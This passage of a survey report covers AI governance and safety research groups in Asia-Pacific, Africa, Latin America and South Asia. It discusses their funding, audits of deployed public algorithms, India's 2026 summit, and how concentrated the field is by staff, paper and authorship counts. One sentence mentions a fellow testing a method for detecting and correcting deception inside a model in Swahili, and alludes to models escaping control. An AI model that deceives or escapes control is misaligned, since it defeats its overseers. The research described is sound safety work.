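Singapore's influence on rules is the easiest to trace in this region. In 2019 its regulators published a Model AI Governance Framework, which advises companies in four areas: internal structures, the degree of human involvement in decisions, the management of operations, and communication with the people affected. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations used the same four areas in its 2024 *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. Both texts are voluntary. Singapore also tries to bring American and Chinese scientists together. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers, who produced the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of shared priorities for technical safety research.

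Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and led its Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development later turned the code into a reporting form, and companies began to publish their answers in 2025. Japanese academics, including Arisa Ema's group at the University of Tokyo, have advised the government on AI for years. The AI Alignment Network, a small non-profit in Tokyo, supports technical researchers.

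In South Korea, the closest links are between the ministries, their own research institutes and the universities. Seoul National University's AI Policy Initiative brings lawyers and engineers together on questions that the AI Basic Act now raises. Under the decree that implements the Act, its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Biden's 2023 executive order used that threshold first, and California's SB 53 also uses it, so Korean regulators seem to have taken it from American practice.

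Australia's groups are small. Good Ancestors, a charity, organised open letters and submissions urging the government to create an AI safety institute. The government announced one in November 2025. It had already promised in 2024 to work with other countries' institutes, so the campaign probably brought forward a decision that ministers were considering. The Gradient Institute, a research non-profit in Sydney, helps companies and officials put principles such as fairness into practice. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute in Canberra, which the government founded in 2001, is more like CSET. Its Critical Technology Tracker uses publication data to compare countries' research strength, with China well ahead in most fields.

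## Research groups in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia

Researchers in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia, which most sources call the Global South, study AI systems that governments, companies and aid agencies already use on local people, such as a score that ranks children for social workers or an app that assigns delivery jobs. They do this more often than researchers in Washington and London, who spend much of their time on what the most capable models might soon make possible. Most groups in these regions are small, and many depend on foreign funding. A few, including one in Nairobi, share the interest in catastrophic risk that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) brought into the field.

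### Who works where

Several of the African groups are in Cape Town. Research ICT Africa, a think tank that first became known for its household surveys of phone and internet use, came to AI through digital policy. Its *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes a three-month fellowship for four researchers who hold or are working towards doctorates at Southern African universities. Another of its fellows, Diana Kemunto Nyakundi, was UNESCO's lead expert for Kenya in a programme that assesses how ready countries are to manage AI, according to her Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Diana Kemunto Nyakundi*.

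Rachel Adams, who used to work at Research ICT Africa, leads the Global Center on AI Governance. Its Global Index on Responsible AI compares how well countries protect human rights in their AI policies. According to the center's *GCG Annual Report* (2026), a team of 13 recruited about 150 researchers from more than 1,000 applicants to collect evidence for the index's second edition. This lets a small team compare countries around the world, but the results depend on how consistently the researchers apply the criteria.

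Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund the centre's main projects. The centre also works with Google and Meta. Its project with Google trained African data protection authorities and produced a white paper on cloud policy. Google has a direct commercial interest in both data protection and cloud policy. A Meta director responsible for privacy policy in the region sits on the centre's advisory board.

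The same Canadian and British funders pay for the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the centre runs with the University of Cape Town (UCT). UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists a planned honours course in AI safety, and its *Research & Innovation Focus* lists tools for spotting disinformation in African languages and a scheme to give African researchers more computing power. At the launch, a British official from DSIT hoped that the hub would become a "centre of gravity for African-led research", according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*. Cape Town has also hosted a fellowship on how AI agents can cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that more than 80 guests came to see the fellows' work, which included a test of whether agents know when to share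 private information.

India has new AI groups and older foreign-policy think tanks. Urvashi Aneja founded Digital Futures Lab, which studies AI's effects on Indian society, including in the courts and on women. IT for Change, in Bengaluru, treats AI as a question of economic justice. The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai, works most closely with the government. The Observer Research Foundation, founded in Delhi in 1990, and Carnegie India, which the Carnegie Endowment opened there in 2016, are more like CSIS. Each has built a large conference with India's foreign ministry, and their interest in AI comes partly from their interest in India's standing abroad.

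Outside Singapore, Southeast Asia has fewer specialised groups. Khazanah Research Institute, which Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund set up, studies AI alongside other social and economic policy. EngageMedia works on digital rights. AI Safety Asia, a young non-profit, tries to bring the region's officials and researchers into debates about safety.

Brazil's two best-known groups worked on internet law before AI. Ronaldo Lemos, a co-founder of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio), helped write the country's internet bill of rights, which became law in 2014. Data Privacy Brasil began with data protection. Derechos Digitales, based in Chile, campaigns on digital rights across Latin America, and GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, examines the algorithms that public agencies use.

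In 2018 the Mexican group C Minds and the British consultancy Oxford Insights wrote a report that informed Mexico's national AI strategy. The strategy lapsed because of a change of government that December.

| Group | Base | Main subject | Activity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | Nairobi | Catastrophic risk | Fellowship, with applications due in February |
| Research ICT Africa | Cape Town | Digital policy, AI and justice | Announced four fellows in March |
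| Global Center on AI Governance | South Africa | Human rights, AI safety in Africa | Prepared the second edition of its index for July |
| Digital Futures Lab | India | Social effects of AI | Announced a safety report on the Global South in May |
| CeRAI, IIT Madras | Chennai | Safe and responsible AI | Helped to launch a network in February |
| IT for Change | Bengaluru | Economic justice | Convened a roundtable in February |
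| Khazanah Research Institute | Kuala Lumpur | Social and economic policy | Member of the new network |
| ITS Rio | Rio de Janeiro | Internet law | Helped to launch the network |
| Data Privacy Brasil | São Paulo | Data protection | Co-organised the roundtable |
| Derechos Digitales | Santiago | Digital rights | Co-organised the roundtable, joined the network |
| GobLab | Santiago | Algorithms in government | Maintains a public register of them |

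### How three of the groups began

#### ILINA in Nairobi

Cecil Abungu studied law at Strathmore University in Nairobi and then at Harvard, and coordinates the ILINA Program while working on a doctorate at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. ILINA's start-up money seems to have come from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which recommended $294,000 for Abungu to organise a research fellowship for undergraduates and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. The fellowship was to cover effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting people far in the future is a moral priority. The grant notice does not name ILINA, but the fellowship fits no other known project of Abungu's.

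When the ILINA Program (2024) advertised for its third year, it offered undergraduates from across Africa a 12-week seminar, in person in Nairobi or online. Fellows would then spend about three months on their own research project in AI governance, technical AI safety, pandemics or animal welfare. They would work at least 20 hours a week and receive a mentor and $3,500. Some alumni had already gone on to GovAI's research fellowship.

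ILINA's clearest difficulty has been the size of its stipends. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Abungu asked for enough to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with other fellowships on extreme AI risk. The appeal was still $79,950 short of its goal. Donations went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian charity that handles money for projects without a legal entity able to receive it. The programme continued despite the shortfall, and *Junior Research Fellowship* advertised governance and technical places for 2026.

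ILINA has a clear route into the international field through its alumni and papers such as Abungu's *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, which CIGI in Canada published. Its route into Kenyan policy is less clear. Strathmore's own centre for technology law has a more direct route, since AI4D's *Developing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Africa* assigns it the job of supplying research to policymakers in Eastern Africa. But the centre has little money to spare. Ford Foundation (2025) awarded it $200,000 in core support over three years, about $67,000 a year, which is less than the cost of six fellows at the rate ILINA wanted to pay.

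#### CeRAI in Chennai

CeRAI had an easier start. In December 2022 Google announced a $1 million grant to IIT Madras for a centre on responsible AI, and the centre opened in 2023 under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist there. The university already had buildings and students, and officials knew it. In an early project, the centre worked with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy in Delhi on how to involve people affected by an AI system in its design.

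In 2025 the electronics and IT ministry chose Ravindran to chair the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines. The guidelines, published that November, advised relying mainly on existing laws for now. A month later CeRAI hosted an official preparatory event for India's AI Impact Summit. The Press Information Bureau's *Chennai to Host Key Pre-Summit Event on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) described a public programme and a closed meeting of one of the summit's working groups, both held in collaboration with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for building up the AI industry. IIT Madras (2025) said the talks focused on an "AI Safety Commons" for the Global South.

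CeRAI's independence is more at risk than its survival. An AI company made the founding gift, and the centre's closest partner in government has the job of promoting AI. The centre can still do critical work. At the December event it launched a study of how apps manage India's gig workers, according to DT Next's *Voices for inclusive governance framework booms at IIT-M's AI conclave*. But it would have a lot to lose by opposing the ministry on something important.

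#### GobLab in Santiago

María Paz Hermosilla set up GobLab in 2017 in the school of government at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, a private Chilean university. It began as a laboratory for public-sector innovation and data science, and many of its trainees were civil servants. The innovation arm of the Inter-American Development Bank then funded a project on ethical algorithms, which allowed GobLab to work with the agencies that were buying and building algorithms.

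Since 2021 it has assessed more than a dozen models in use in Chile's public sector for bias and transparency, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard's study of AI auditing. It also keeps a public register of the algorithms the state uses. Its policy work has been administrative, and has included working with the state purchasing agency on standard tender conditions for AI and with Chile's transparency council on what agencies should disclose. A purchasing condition can change what an agency buys even if there is no AI law.

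GobLab's main constraint is access, because an agency can decline to have its model assessed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not count its work as full audits because its published case summaries are short. Agencies may be willing to take part only if the summaries are short. Outsiders learn less from them, but many of these systems would otherwise not be assessed at all.

### Labour, language and catastrophic risk

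The Cape Town groups use "AI safety" more broadly than GovAI or RAND. Samuel Segun of the Global Center on AI Governance led a white paper on an African agenda for AI safety. It lists disinformation, surveillance, bias, cybercrime, job losses and environmental damage among the harms that conditions in Africa could make worse, and it calls for tests in more than 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reports on a discussion of the white paper, at which Scott Timcke said that red teaming and technical safeguards would not be enough because governments, security agencies and emergency services also had to learn to work together.

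The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which is not binding, has a similar breadth. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) explains that the strategy sorts risks by the kind of harm, with categories for environmental harm, harm from faults such as bias, harm to the structure of society, and harm to African values. The EU's AI Act instead sorts systems by how dangerous they are. The African approach gives electronic waste and data centres' water use a clear place in the policy, but it is less helpful to an official deciding which systems to inspect first.

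Research groups in these countries also approach labour differently. CSET's workforce team is concerned with American competitiveness, while CeRAI's gig-work study examines software that manages workers. Digital Futures Lab's newsletter *Issue #32* (2026) summarises an article by its researcher Sasha John, who argues that the rush to teach young people AI skills may put them at a disadvantage.

The two agendas come closest together on language. Safeguards are weaker outside English, as the government institutes' joint tests showed, and most African languages have few tests of any kind. Volunteers and public institutions are building some of what is missing. Masakhane, a community of researchers, works on African languages, and a Chilean centre leads Latam-GPT, a model built by institutions in fifteen countries. One of ILINA's fellows is testing whether a method for detecting and correcting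 deception inside a model still works in Swahili, according to the fellow's personal page, ashioyajotham's *Now* (2026). A failure there would matter both to people who worry about a model escaping control and to people who want the same protection for Swahili speakers.

Some basic data on public understanding of AI is also new. The Global Center on AI Governance added questions on AI to a national survey of 3,095 South Africans and found that about two-thirds understood very little of what the term meant. This limited understanding makes it hard to justify a policy by saying the public was consulted.

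ILINA's approach to catastrophic risk is much closer to that of GovAI in London than to that of research groups in Cape Town. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* describes the organisation's purpose as helping decision-makers through the transition to advanced AI. The ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invited research on large biological attacks, on how existing law could prevent catastrophe, and on what Global South governments could do to steer AI development towards safety. It also included the question of how to make those governments more concerned about existential risk, which assumes that they should be.

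Critics of the field often treat such priorities as an import from rich countries. That objection is weaker when African researchers hold them, and an engineered pandemic would affect Kenya too. But the objection still has some force, because the early money came from a funder that wanted more people to work on these risks. Foundations rarely look for researchers to work on behalf of the people most affected by a faulty welfare system.

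### Who examines the systems already in use

Governments in the Global South are using AI much faster than anyone is checking it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing in July 2026, cite an inventory of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, but count fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found no full published audit of a system in use in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Brazil's national AI plan sets aside less than 0.5% of its roughly $4.25 billion budget for oversight, or at most about $21 million.

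Because of this gap, Galdon Clavell and Magaard object to the new government AI institutes, which study frontier models. They write that no institute's mandate covers monitoring a welfare or hospital AI system after launch, measuring its effects on the people it scores, or holding anyone responsible for harm. Rich countries also have other forms of scrutiny. The British government, for example, counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024. In most of the Global South, they say, the institutes are the only form of scrutiny.

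#### A model that scores children

Their best evidence is an audit that its commissioners never published. In 2019 and 2020 their organisation, Eticas, examined a Latin American government's system for finding children at risk. The system used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children and alerted local offices to the 5% with the highest scores. Eticas found that the model predicted whether the authorities would separate a child from the family, not whether the child would be harmed, because separation was the outcome the data predicted best. A child who suffered abuse but never came to the agency's attention would count as a success for the model.

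The model's developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk. At the level that triggered alerts, however, it flagged only 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. About 3 children in 1,000 were separated. Among a typical 1,000 children, the system would raise 50 alerts, of which about two would be correct, and would miss one child who was later separated. This may be acceptable if an alert leads to a friendly visit, but it would be alarming if officials treated the alert as a finding.

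The developers had left out indigenous status to avoid discrimination, but indigenous children still received higher scores, and the omission made the difference harder to monitor. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had excluded them from its training and testing. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but outsiders could not read it and so could not check whether the ministry fixed anything.

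The Inter-American Development Bank published Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. Using 2,874 records from one hospital, the auditors found that among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were right for 68% of the men but only 39% of the women. They also found it most likely to underestimate the danger for younger women. They recommended warning staff and recalibrating the system, neither of which requires access to a frontier model or a large laboratory.

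#### How far the argument holds

Eticas sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an association of auditors, so both would benefit if more people had to buy audits. Two of the three audits they rely on are unpublished, so readers can't check their findings. Their central point still holds. Even the British institute, which tests some models after launch, has no reason to test a Latin American welfare score, and the developer of such a system has no duty to show it to anyone.

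In 2022 a court in Buenos Aires ordered technical examinations of the city's facial recognition system after two civil-society groups challenged it. The examinations showed that the city had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives to which the law limited searches, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. The ruling, based on ordinary constitutional law, was a stronger result than any of the audits achieved, but it required a lawsuit and a judge willing to order access. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit a system that matches records to decide who qualifies for welfare, but could not get access.

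Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year in dedicated funding for AI in international development, and they know of none that requires independent evaluation as a condition of a grant. They want funders to require evaluation in proportion to a system's power over people, pay for it from the deployment budget, and guarantee in the contract that the findings will be public.

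They have tried a lighter version with the German development agency GIZ, assessing thirteen projects in Africa and Asia. The advice often took little effort to follow. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields, it included balancing the numbers of men and women in the data and removing farmers' names before release. But teams that followed the advice gained no certificate, contract or extra funding, so compliance depended on goodwill.

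A legal duty would not be enough without enforcement. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but according to the paper, fewer than 5% of the employers covered did so. A funder can at least withhold the next payment, though it may hesitate to publish an audit that embarrasses a government it must keep working with. The report on the children's system went unpublished even though an international funder had asked for the audit.

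### After India's AI Impact Summit

In February 2026 India hosted the first of the international AI summits to take place in the Global South. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) had already argued in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, that international AI governance rests on the assumptions of better-resourced countries and overlooks harms elsewhere. Days before the summit, Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, called it a chance to test and formalize new forms of cooperation among Global South countries.

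The summit's main result for research groups was the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which Digital Futures Lab, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio, CeRAI and the International Innovation Corps launched with fifteen members. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* records that officials, companies and academics attended. The members include Derechos Digitales, Khazanah Research Institute, Masakhane's language hub and Karya, an Indian company that pays people to produce language data.

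The Global Center on AI Governance describes the members as coming from Africa, India and Latin America. Most of the founders do, but Khazanah is Malaysian, and Cognizant's AI laboratory and the Collective Intelligence Project are American. Including them may bring money and technical help. It also means that a network calling for independent evaluation has a large technology company's laboratory among its members.

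Other groups used the summit to meet. Global Network Initiative's *On the eve of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a large official side event that the organisation ran with National Law University Delhi on 17 February. IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* (2026) reports that on 18 February more than 40 civil-society organisations, researchers and others joined a roundtable on moving from "red lines" to "baselines". Its organisers included Data Privacy Brasil, Derechos Digitales, EngageMedia and Research ICT Africa, along with the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society, which had helped run the campaign for AI red lines the year before. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* records another roundtable, where people from AI Safety South Africa and the Cape Town hub met Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's technology envoy.

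The Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network links policymakers from Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda, India and Indonesia. The Global Center on AI Governance serves as its secretariat. Members held a closed meeting at the summit to discuss infrastructure, regulation and safety, and later turned the discussions into a document on cooperation. The center has a team of 13, and running the secretariat is probably a better way for it to reach ministries than publishing more reports.

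In May the new network announced a *Global South AI Safety Report*, co-chaired by Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate. It will study how people in these countries build and use AI, record the harms and identify where existing safety frameworks fall short. Digital Futures Lab hopes to publish the first edition before the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027. In a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the network also asked for safety tests that suit local conditions and for evaluators who do not depend on AI companies' own reports.

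The summit did not give anyone the power or the duty to inspect systems in use. The largest new sum came from outside the summit, when Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership in May for health, education and economic mobility in low- and middle-income countries, partly as credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the ambition but warn that many public services may come to depend on one company's model, that the model will be evaluated on the company's own benchmarks, and that nobody knows what the services will cost once the credits run out.

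## How concentrated the work is, by four ways of counting

Most research groups in Africa, Latin America and South Asia are small, but their share of the field depends on what one counts. AI governance has no official register of researchers, so any measure of concentration (the share that the few largest countries, cities or organisations hold) has to use a substitute. Four are available: the staff of known organisations, published papers, the writers of the main international report on AI risks, and seats on the UN scientific panel on AI. The United States accounts for about 37% of the staff, 21% of papers on AI safety, 33% of the report's writers and 5% of the panel. Some of this spread reflects real differences between countries, and some comes from how people compiled the data.

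### Staff

McAleese (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the equivalent of about 600 people were working full time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The number of researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar also grew, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025.

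The non-technical table lists 45 organisations with 489 FTE in total, although the text of one version of the post gives 49 organisations and 500 FTE. That table doesn't record countries, so the one below counts all of an organisation's staff at its main office, even if some work elsewhere.

| Place | Organisations, with McAleese's FTE | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CSET 20, Epoch AI 20, AI Objectives Institute 16, Open Philanthropy 15, AI Now Institute 15, OpenAI 10, Future of Life Institute 10, the federal testing centre 10, CARMA 10, Safe AI Forum 8, Encode AI 7, Rethink Priorities 5, Stanford HAI 5, Machine Intelligence Research Institute 5, AI Futures Project 5, Cosmos Institute 5, Center for AI Safety 5, Transformative Futures Institute 4, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI 3, AI Impacts 3, AI Policy Institute 1, AI Lab Watch 1 | 183 | 37% |
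| United Kingdom | GovAI 40, Leverhulme Centre 25, AI Security Institute 25, Ada Lovelace Institute 15, DeepMind 10, ControlAI 10, Forethought 8, Centre for Long-Term Resilience 5, Center on Long-Term Risk 5, CSER 3 | 146 | 30% |
| European Union | European AI Office 50, PauseAI 20, The Future Society 18, SaferAI 14, AI Whistleblower Initiative 5, CeSIA 5, AI Standards Lab 2 | 114 | 23% |
| China | Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence 12, China AI Safety and Development Association 10, Concordia AI 8, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance 5 | 35 | 7% |
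| Switzerland | Simon Institute 10, International AI Governance Alliance 1 | 11 | 2% |

The United States and Britain together have 329 FTE, two-thirds of the total. The list has no organisation in Africa, Latin America, India, Canada, Japan, South Korea or Australia.

The Future Society is hard to place, and where it is counted visibly changes the shares. It works in both the United States and Europe, and its profile on the jobs site Idealist gives its location as Boston. Moving its 18 FTE to the American row would raise the American share to 41% and cut the EU's to 20%. PauseAI, a campaign group, is a Dutch foundation, and a German association hosts the AI Whistleblower Initiative, so both belong in the EU row. Other doubtful cases, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, are too small to change the shares much.

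Government bodies have a large effect on the totals. The European AI Office, the biggest entry on the list, accounts for 50 of the EU's 114 FTE. Excluding the official British, American and European bodies and the teams at OpenAI and DeepMind leaves 384 FTE, of which 163 (42%) are American. Also excluding the two Chinese organisations with the closest state ties, the association and the Beijing Institute, raises the American share to 44% and leaves the British share at 30%.

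#### What the list leaves out

This count leaves out RAND, CNAS and CSIS, three of the four institutions at the centre of the Washington debate. Adding them means guessing how many of their people work on AI governance. If each had 20 FTE, the figure McAleese gives for CSET, the American share would rise from 37% to 44% and the British share would fall to 27%.

The United States would need 123 more FTE, with nothing added elsewhere, to reach half the total. That is plausible. The count also omits the Institute for Law & AI, which had a core staff of 28 at the end of 2025, and it includes only 20 people at CSET, whose website listed 49 staff in July 2026. These two changes and the assumed 60 people at RAND, CNAS and CSIS add up to 117 FTE. However, McAleese tried to count only people who work on AI, and not all of CSET's staff do.

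Groups outside the United States are missing too, though most are small. Including the 13 people at the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa would raise Africa's share from zero to just under 3%. ILINA in Nairobi, CeRAI in Chennai and GobLab in Santiago are also missing. Many such groups describe their subject as digital rights or responsible AI, so Africa's share of zero partly reflects which groups use the words "AI safety".

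Readers of McAleese's post on the Effective Altruism Forum found errors in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group on the technical list, objected that the post counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. That misses many academics and, the researcher thought, many Chinese groups. McAleese agreed with the point about what the post measured.

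A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre thought the list overcounted the centre's staff, since perhaps a quarter of its 25 full-time-equivalent staff work on the governance of very advanced AI. That correction would reduce the British share to 27%. The researcher also saw no reason to include DeepMind but not Anthropic or xAI. Another reader was surprised not to find Good Ancestors, Pour Demain or the Centre for Future Generations, which has its headquarters in Brussels, according to its *Our mission*. McAleese had not come across these three organisations.

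Many of these gaps come from the method. McAleese found organisations through Google searches and an AI research tool, looked at their websites, staff lists and publications, and then made what the post calls "an intuitive guess". A reader of the post on the forum LessWrong noticed that McAleese had revised the technical figures for past years upward, and suggested the current count might be too low by 50% to 100%.

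If the non-technical list were missing about 245 FTE, half as many as it includes, the American share could be anywhere from 25% to 58%, depending on where those people worked. Several of the largest known omissions are in Washington, so a share of 40–50% seems most likely.

### Oxford's share, and where people trained

Oxford had 8 FTE on McAleese's list in September 2025, all at Forethought, or 1.6% of the total. Including GovAI's 40 FTE would raise Oxford's share to 9.8%, but GovAI had moved to London five months before McAleese published. London had 110 FTE by then, more than a fifth of the whole list and three-quarters of the British total, and Cambridge had 28.

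The low figure understates Oxford's share because the list omits the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford Internet Institute and the Institute for Ethics in AI. If each had 10 people working on AI governance, Oxford's share would be about 7%.

Neither figure shows how many people in the field trained in Oxford. A list of organisations doesn't include career histories, but the names in other records suggest that the share is much larger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 71 informal reviewers. At least four of them once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute or its governance programme: Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Anders Sandberg. A count by current address places these people in other cities, although several of them had their first job in the field in Oxford.

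Oxford also has a larger share of the report's writers than of McAleese's list. Two of the 33 writers work at the university and two at Forethought, 12% in total.

### Papers on AI safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET data project, counts research articles by country. It credits an article to every country where at least one author's organisation is based, so a paper with authors at organisations in the United States and Japan counts once for each country. The figures below cover 2019 to 2024. "Highly cited" means the 10% of each year's articles with the most citations.

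| Country | AI safety articles | Share of all | Share of highly cited | Growth, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | 1,481% |

The United States' lead over China is about the same among highly cited articles as among all articles, even though the American share rises from 21% to 30%. The United States had 1.75 times as many articles as China overall and 1.79 times as many highly cited ones.

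Both countries' shares rise partly because many articles in the database don't list where their authors work, so they count toward the total but not toward any country. The ten leading countries account for at most about 56% of all articles but up to 74% of the highly cited ones, so the highly cited articles probably list their authors' workplaces more often. They may also have authors in more countries.

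India's position is weaker by citations than by article count. Its output grew almost sixteenfold in five years, but its articles average 13 citations each, compared with 48 for American articles.

Seven of the ten organisations with the most articles are American, two are Chinese and one is German. Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646, followed by Tsinghua with 588. Tsinghua ranks first for highly cited articles. No British organisation is in the top ten by either count.

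#### What ETO counts as AI safety

ETO's category covers many technical subjects but little policy. ETO defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what they should in real use, with minimal harmful side effects. This includes explaining a model's decisions, removing bias and protecting a system from misleading inputs.

Public policy research is "less likely to meet" ETO's definition, even when it discusses AI safety. For example, an article on how widespread AI might destabilise some kinds of government would not count. Research agendas don't count either, so the definition would exclude Dafoe's 2018 agenda for AI governance. It would probably also exclude much of what GovAI, RAND and CNAS publish. ETO's figures therefore describe the neighbouring technical field better than they describe think tanks' work.

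A computer model sorts the articles, and staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to develop it, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying database. When a second person checked 256 of them, the two agreed 75% of the time. In a test, about 73% of the articles that the model marked as AI safety were about AI safety, and the model found about 80% of the AI safety articles. Such errors would distort the national shares only if they were more common for some countries than for others, which is possible because people in different countries favour different subjects.

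The larger distortion is that the Almanac, the tool that presents these figures, includes only articles with an English title or abstract. ETO's *Documentation* for the tool explains that Chinese policies have made Chinese publication data hard to obtain, and warns readers to be especially careful with figures about China. China's 12% is best read as a minimum for its share of published work. Unpublished military and commercial research is missing for every country.

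#### Why the American share fell

An earlier ETO edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, put the American share at 40% of articles from 2017 to 2022 and 58% of the highly cited ones. Another, *Still a drop in the bucket*, put it at 30% and 44% for 2018 to 2023. The latest figures are 21% and 30%, so the American share seems to have halved in two editions, while China's share of all articles stayed at 12%.

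The method changed before the latest edition. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new system for matching authors to organisations and countries, which added 3.5 million country affiliations but also corrected errors, so some publication counts fell. ETO also dropped Web of Science, a commercial database, and with it about 7% of its publications. It found that this loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so the new matching is the more likely cause of changes in national shares. The database's log dates the change to October 2025, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019 to 2024 figures use the improved data.

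About 13,500 of the roughly 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or 30 per cent, were American. The next edition dropped 2018, which had few articles, and added 2024, which had many. That should have raised the American total, but it fell to 11,829, so the corrections probably explain at least part of the drop.

The earlier drop, from 40% to 30%, is suspicious for a similar reason. The total grew by about 15,000 articles between those two editions, but the American count grew by only about 1,500. It is hard to believe that Americans contributed to only a tenth of the growth after writing 40% of the papers until then. Differences in the data are a likelier explanation than a sudden fall in the American share. Some real decline is still plausible, since Chinese output grew more than five times as fast as American output over the latest period, but the three editions aren't enough to measure it.

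#### Compared with AI research in general

AI research as a whole is also concentrated in a few countries. Draux, a data scientist at the research-data company Digital Science, found in *Research on artificial intelligence* that the United States produced 30% of AI papers from 2014 to 2023 and China 18%, though China published the most in 2023. Africa, South America and most Asian countries together produced less than 5% over the decade.

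ETO's new figures allow a comparison between fields of AI research using the same method. China leads slightly in research on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, with 19% of articles to the United States' 18%. The United States leads in medical uses of AI, by 21% to 15%, and by more in AI safety, at 21% to 12%. Chinese researchers are very active in AI but less so in AI safety, at least in English.

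### Papers on AI bias

Research on AI bias, where systems treat some groups unfairly, appears far more concentrated than AI safety research does in ETO's data. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers, almost all published since 2015, and classified each by hand. Four of the five researchers work at a Nepali centre for AI research, so this is one of the few measurements of the field from outside its main countries.

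The first author, usually the person who led the work, was at an American institution for 337 papers (48.7%). China followed with 51 papers, Britain with 47, Germany with 39 and India with 20.

Shrestha and colleagues summarise the imbalance with a Gini coefficient, which economists often use to measure income inequality. The formula is G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m), where n is the number of countries, m is the average number of papers per country, xᵢ and xⱼ are the numbers of papers from two countries, and the sum covers every pair of countries in both orders. A value of 0 means that all countries have the same number of papers, and the value approaches 1 as one country comes to have nearly all of them.

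Suppose four countries have 40 papers between them. If each has 10, the coefficient is 0. If one has 28 and the others 4 each, it is 0.45. If one has all 40, it is 0.75, the highest possible value for four countries.

For first-authored papers on AI bias, the coefficient across 52 countries is 0.78. The average country has 13 papers, and two countries picked at random differ by about 21 papers. The coefficient across institutions is only 0.39, because American papers come from many universities. A student who wants to study AI bias has plenty of choices in the United States but few or none in most other countries.

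The coefficient of 0.78 measures inequality only among countries with at least one first-authored paper. Including the other members of the United Nations, which have none, would raise it to about 0.94.

The work is most concentrated in general research on fairness, where American institutions led 58.3% of papers. Concentration may also matter most there, because other researchers borrow the definitions and tests that this research supplies. In health care, American institutions led 45.2% of papers, and several other countries had substantial shares. Shrestha and colleagues worry that a fairness test designed for one society may miss bias in another. Their earlier work found that language models showed forms of bias in Nepal that existing tests did not fully capture. They acknowledge that the new data don't establish a link between concentration and worse methods.

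Like ETO's, their sample favors English-language work. They searched mainly English-language databases, plus the proceedings of one leading conference on fairness, so they probably missed papers in other languages and in regional journals. They think broader coverage would change the size of the imbalance but not its direction. This seems right, since the American total is more than six times the next largest.

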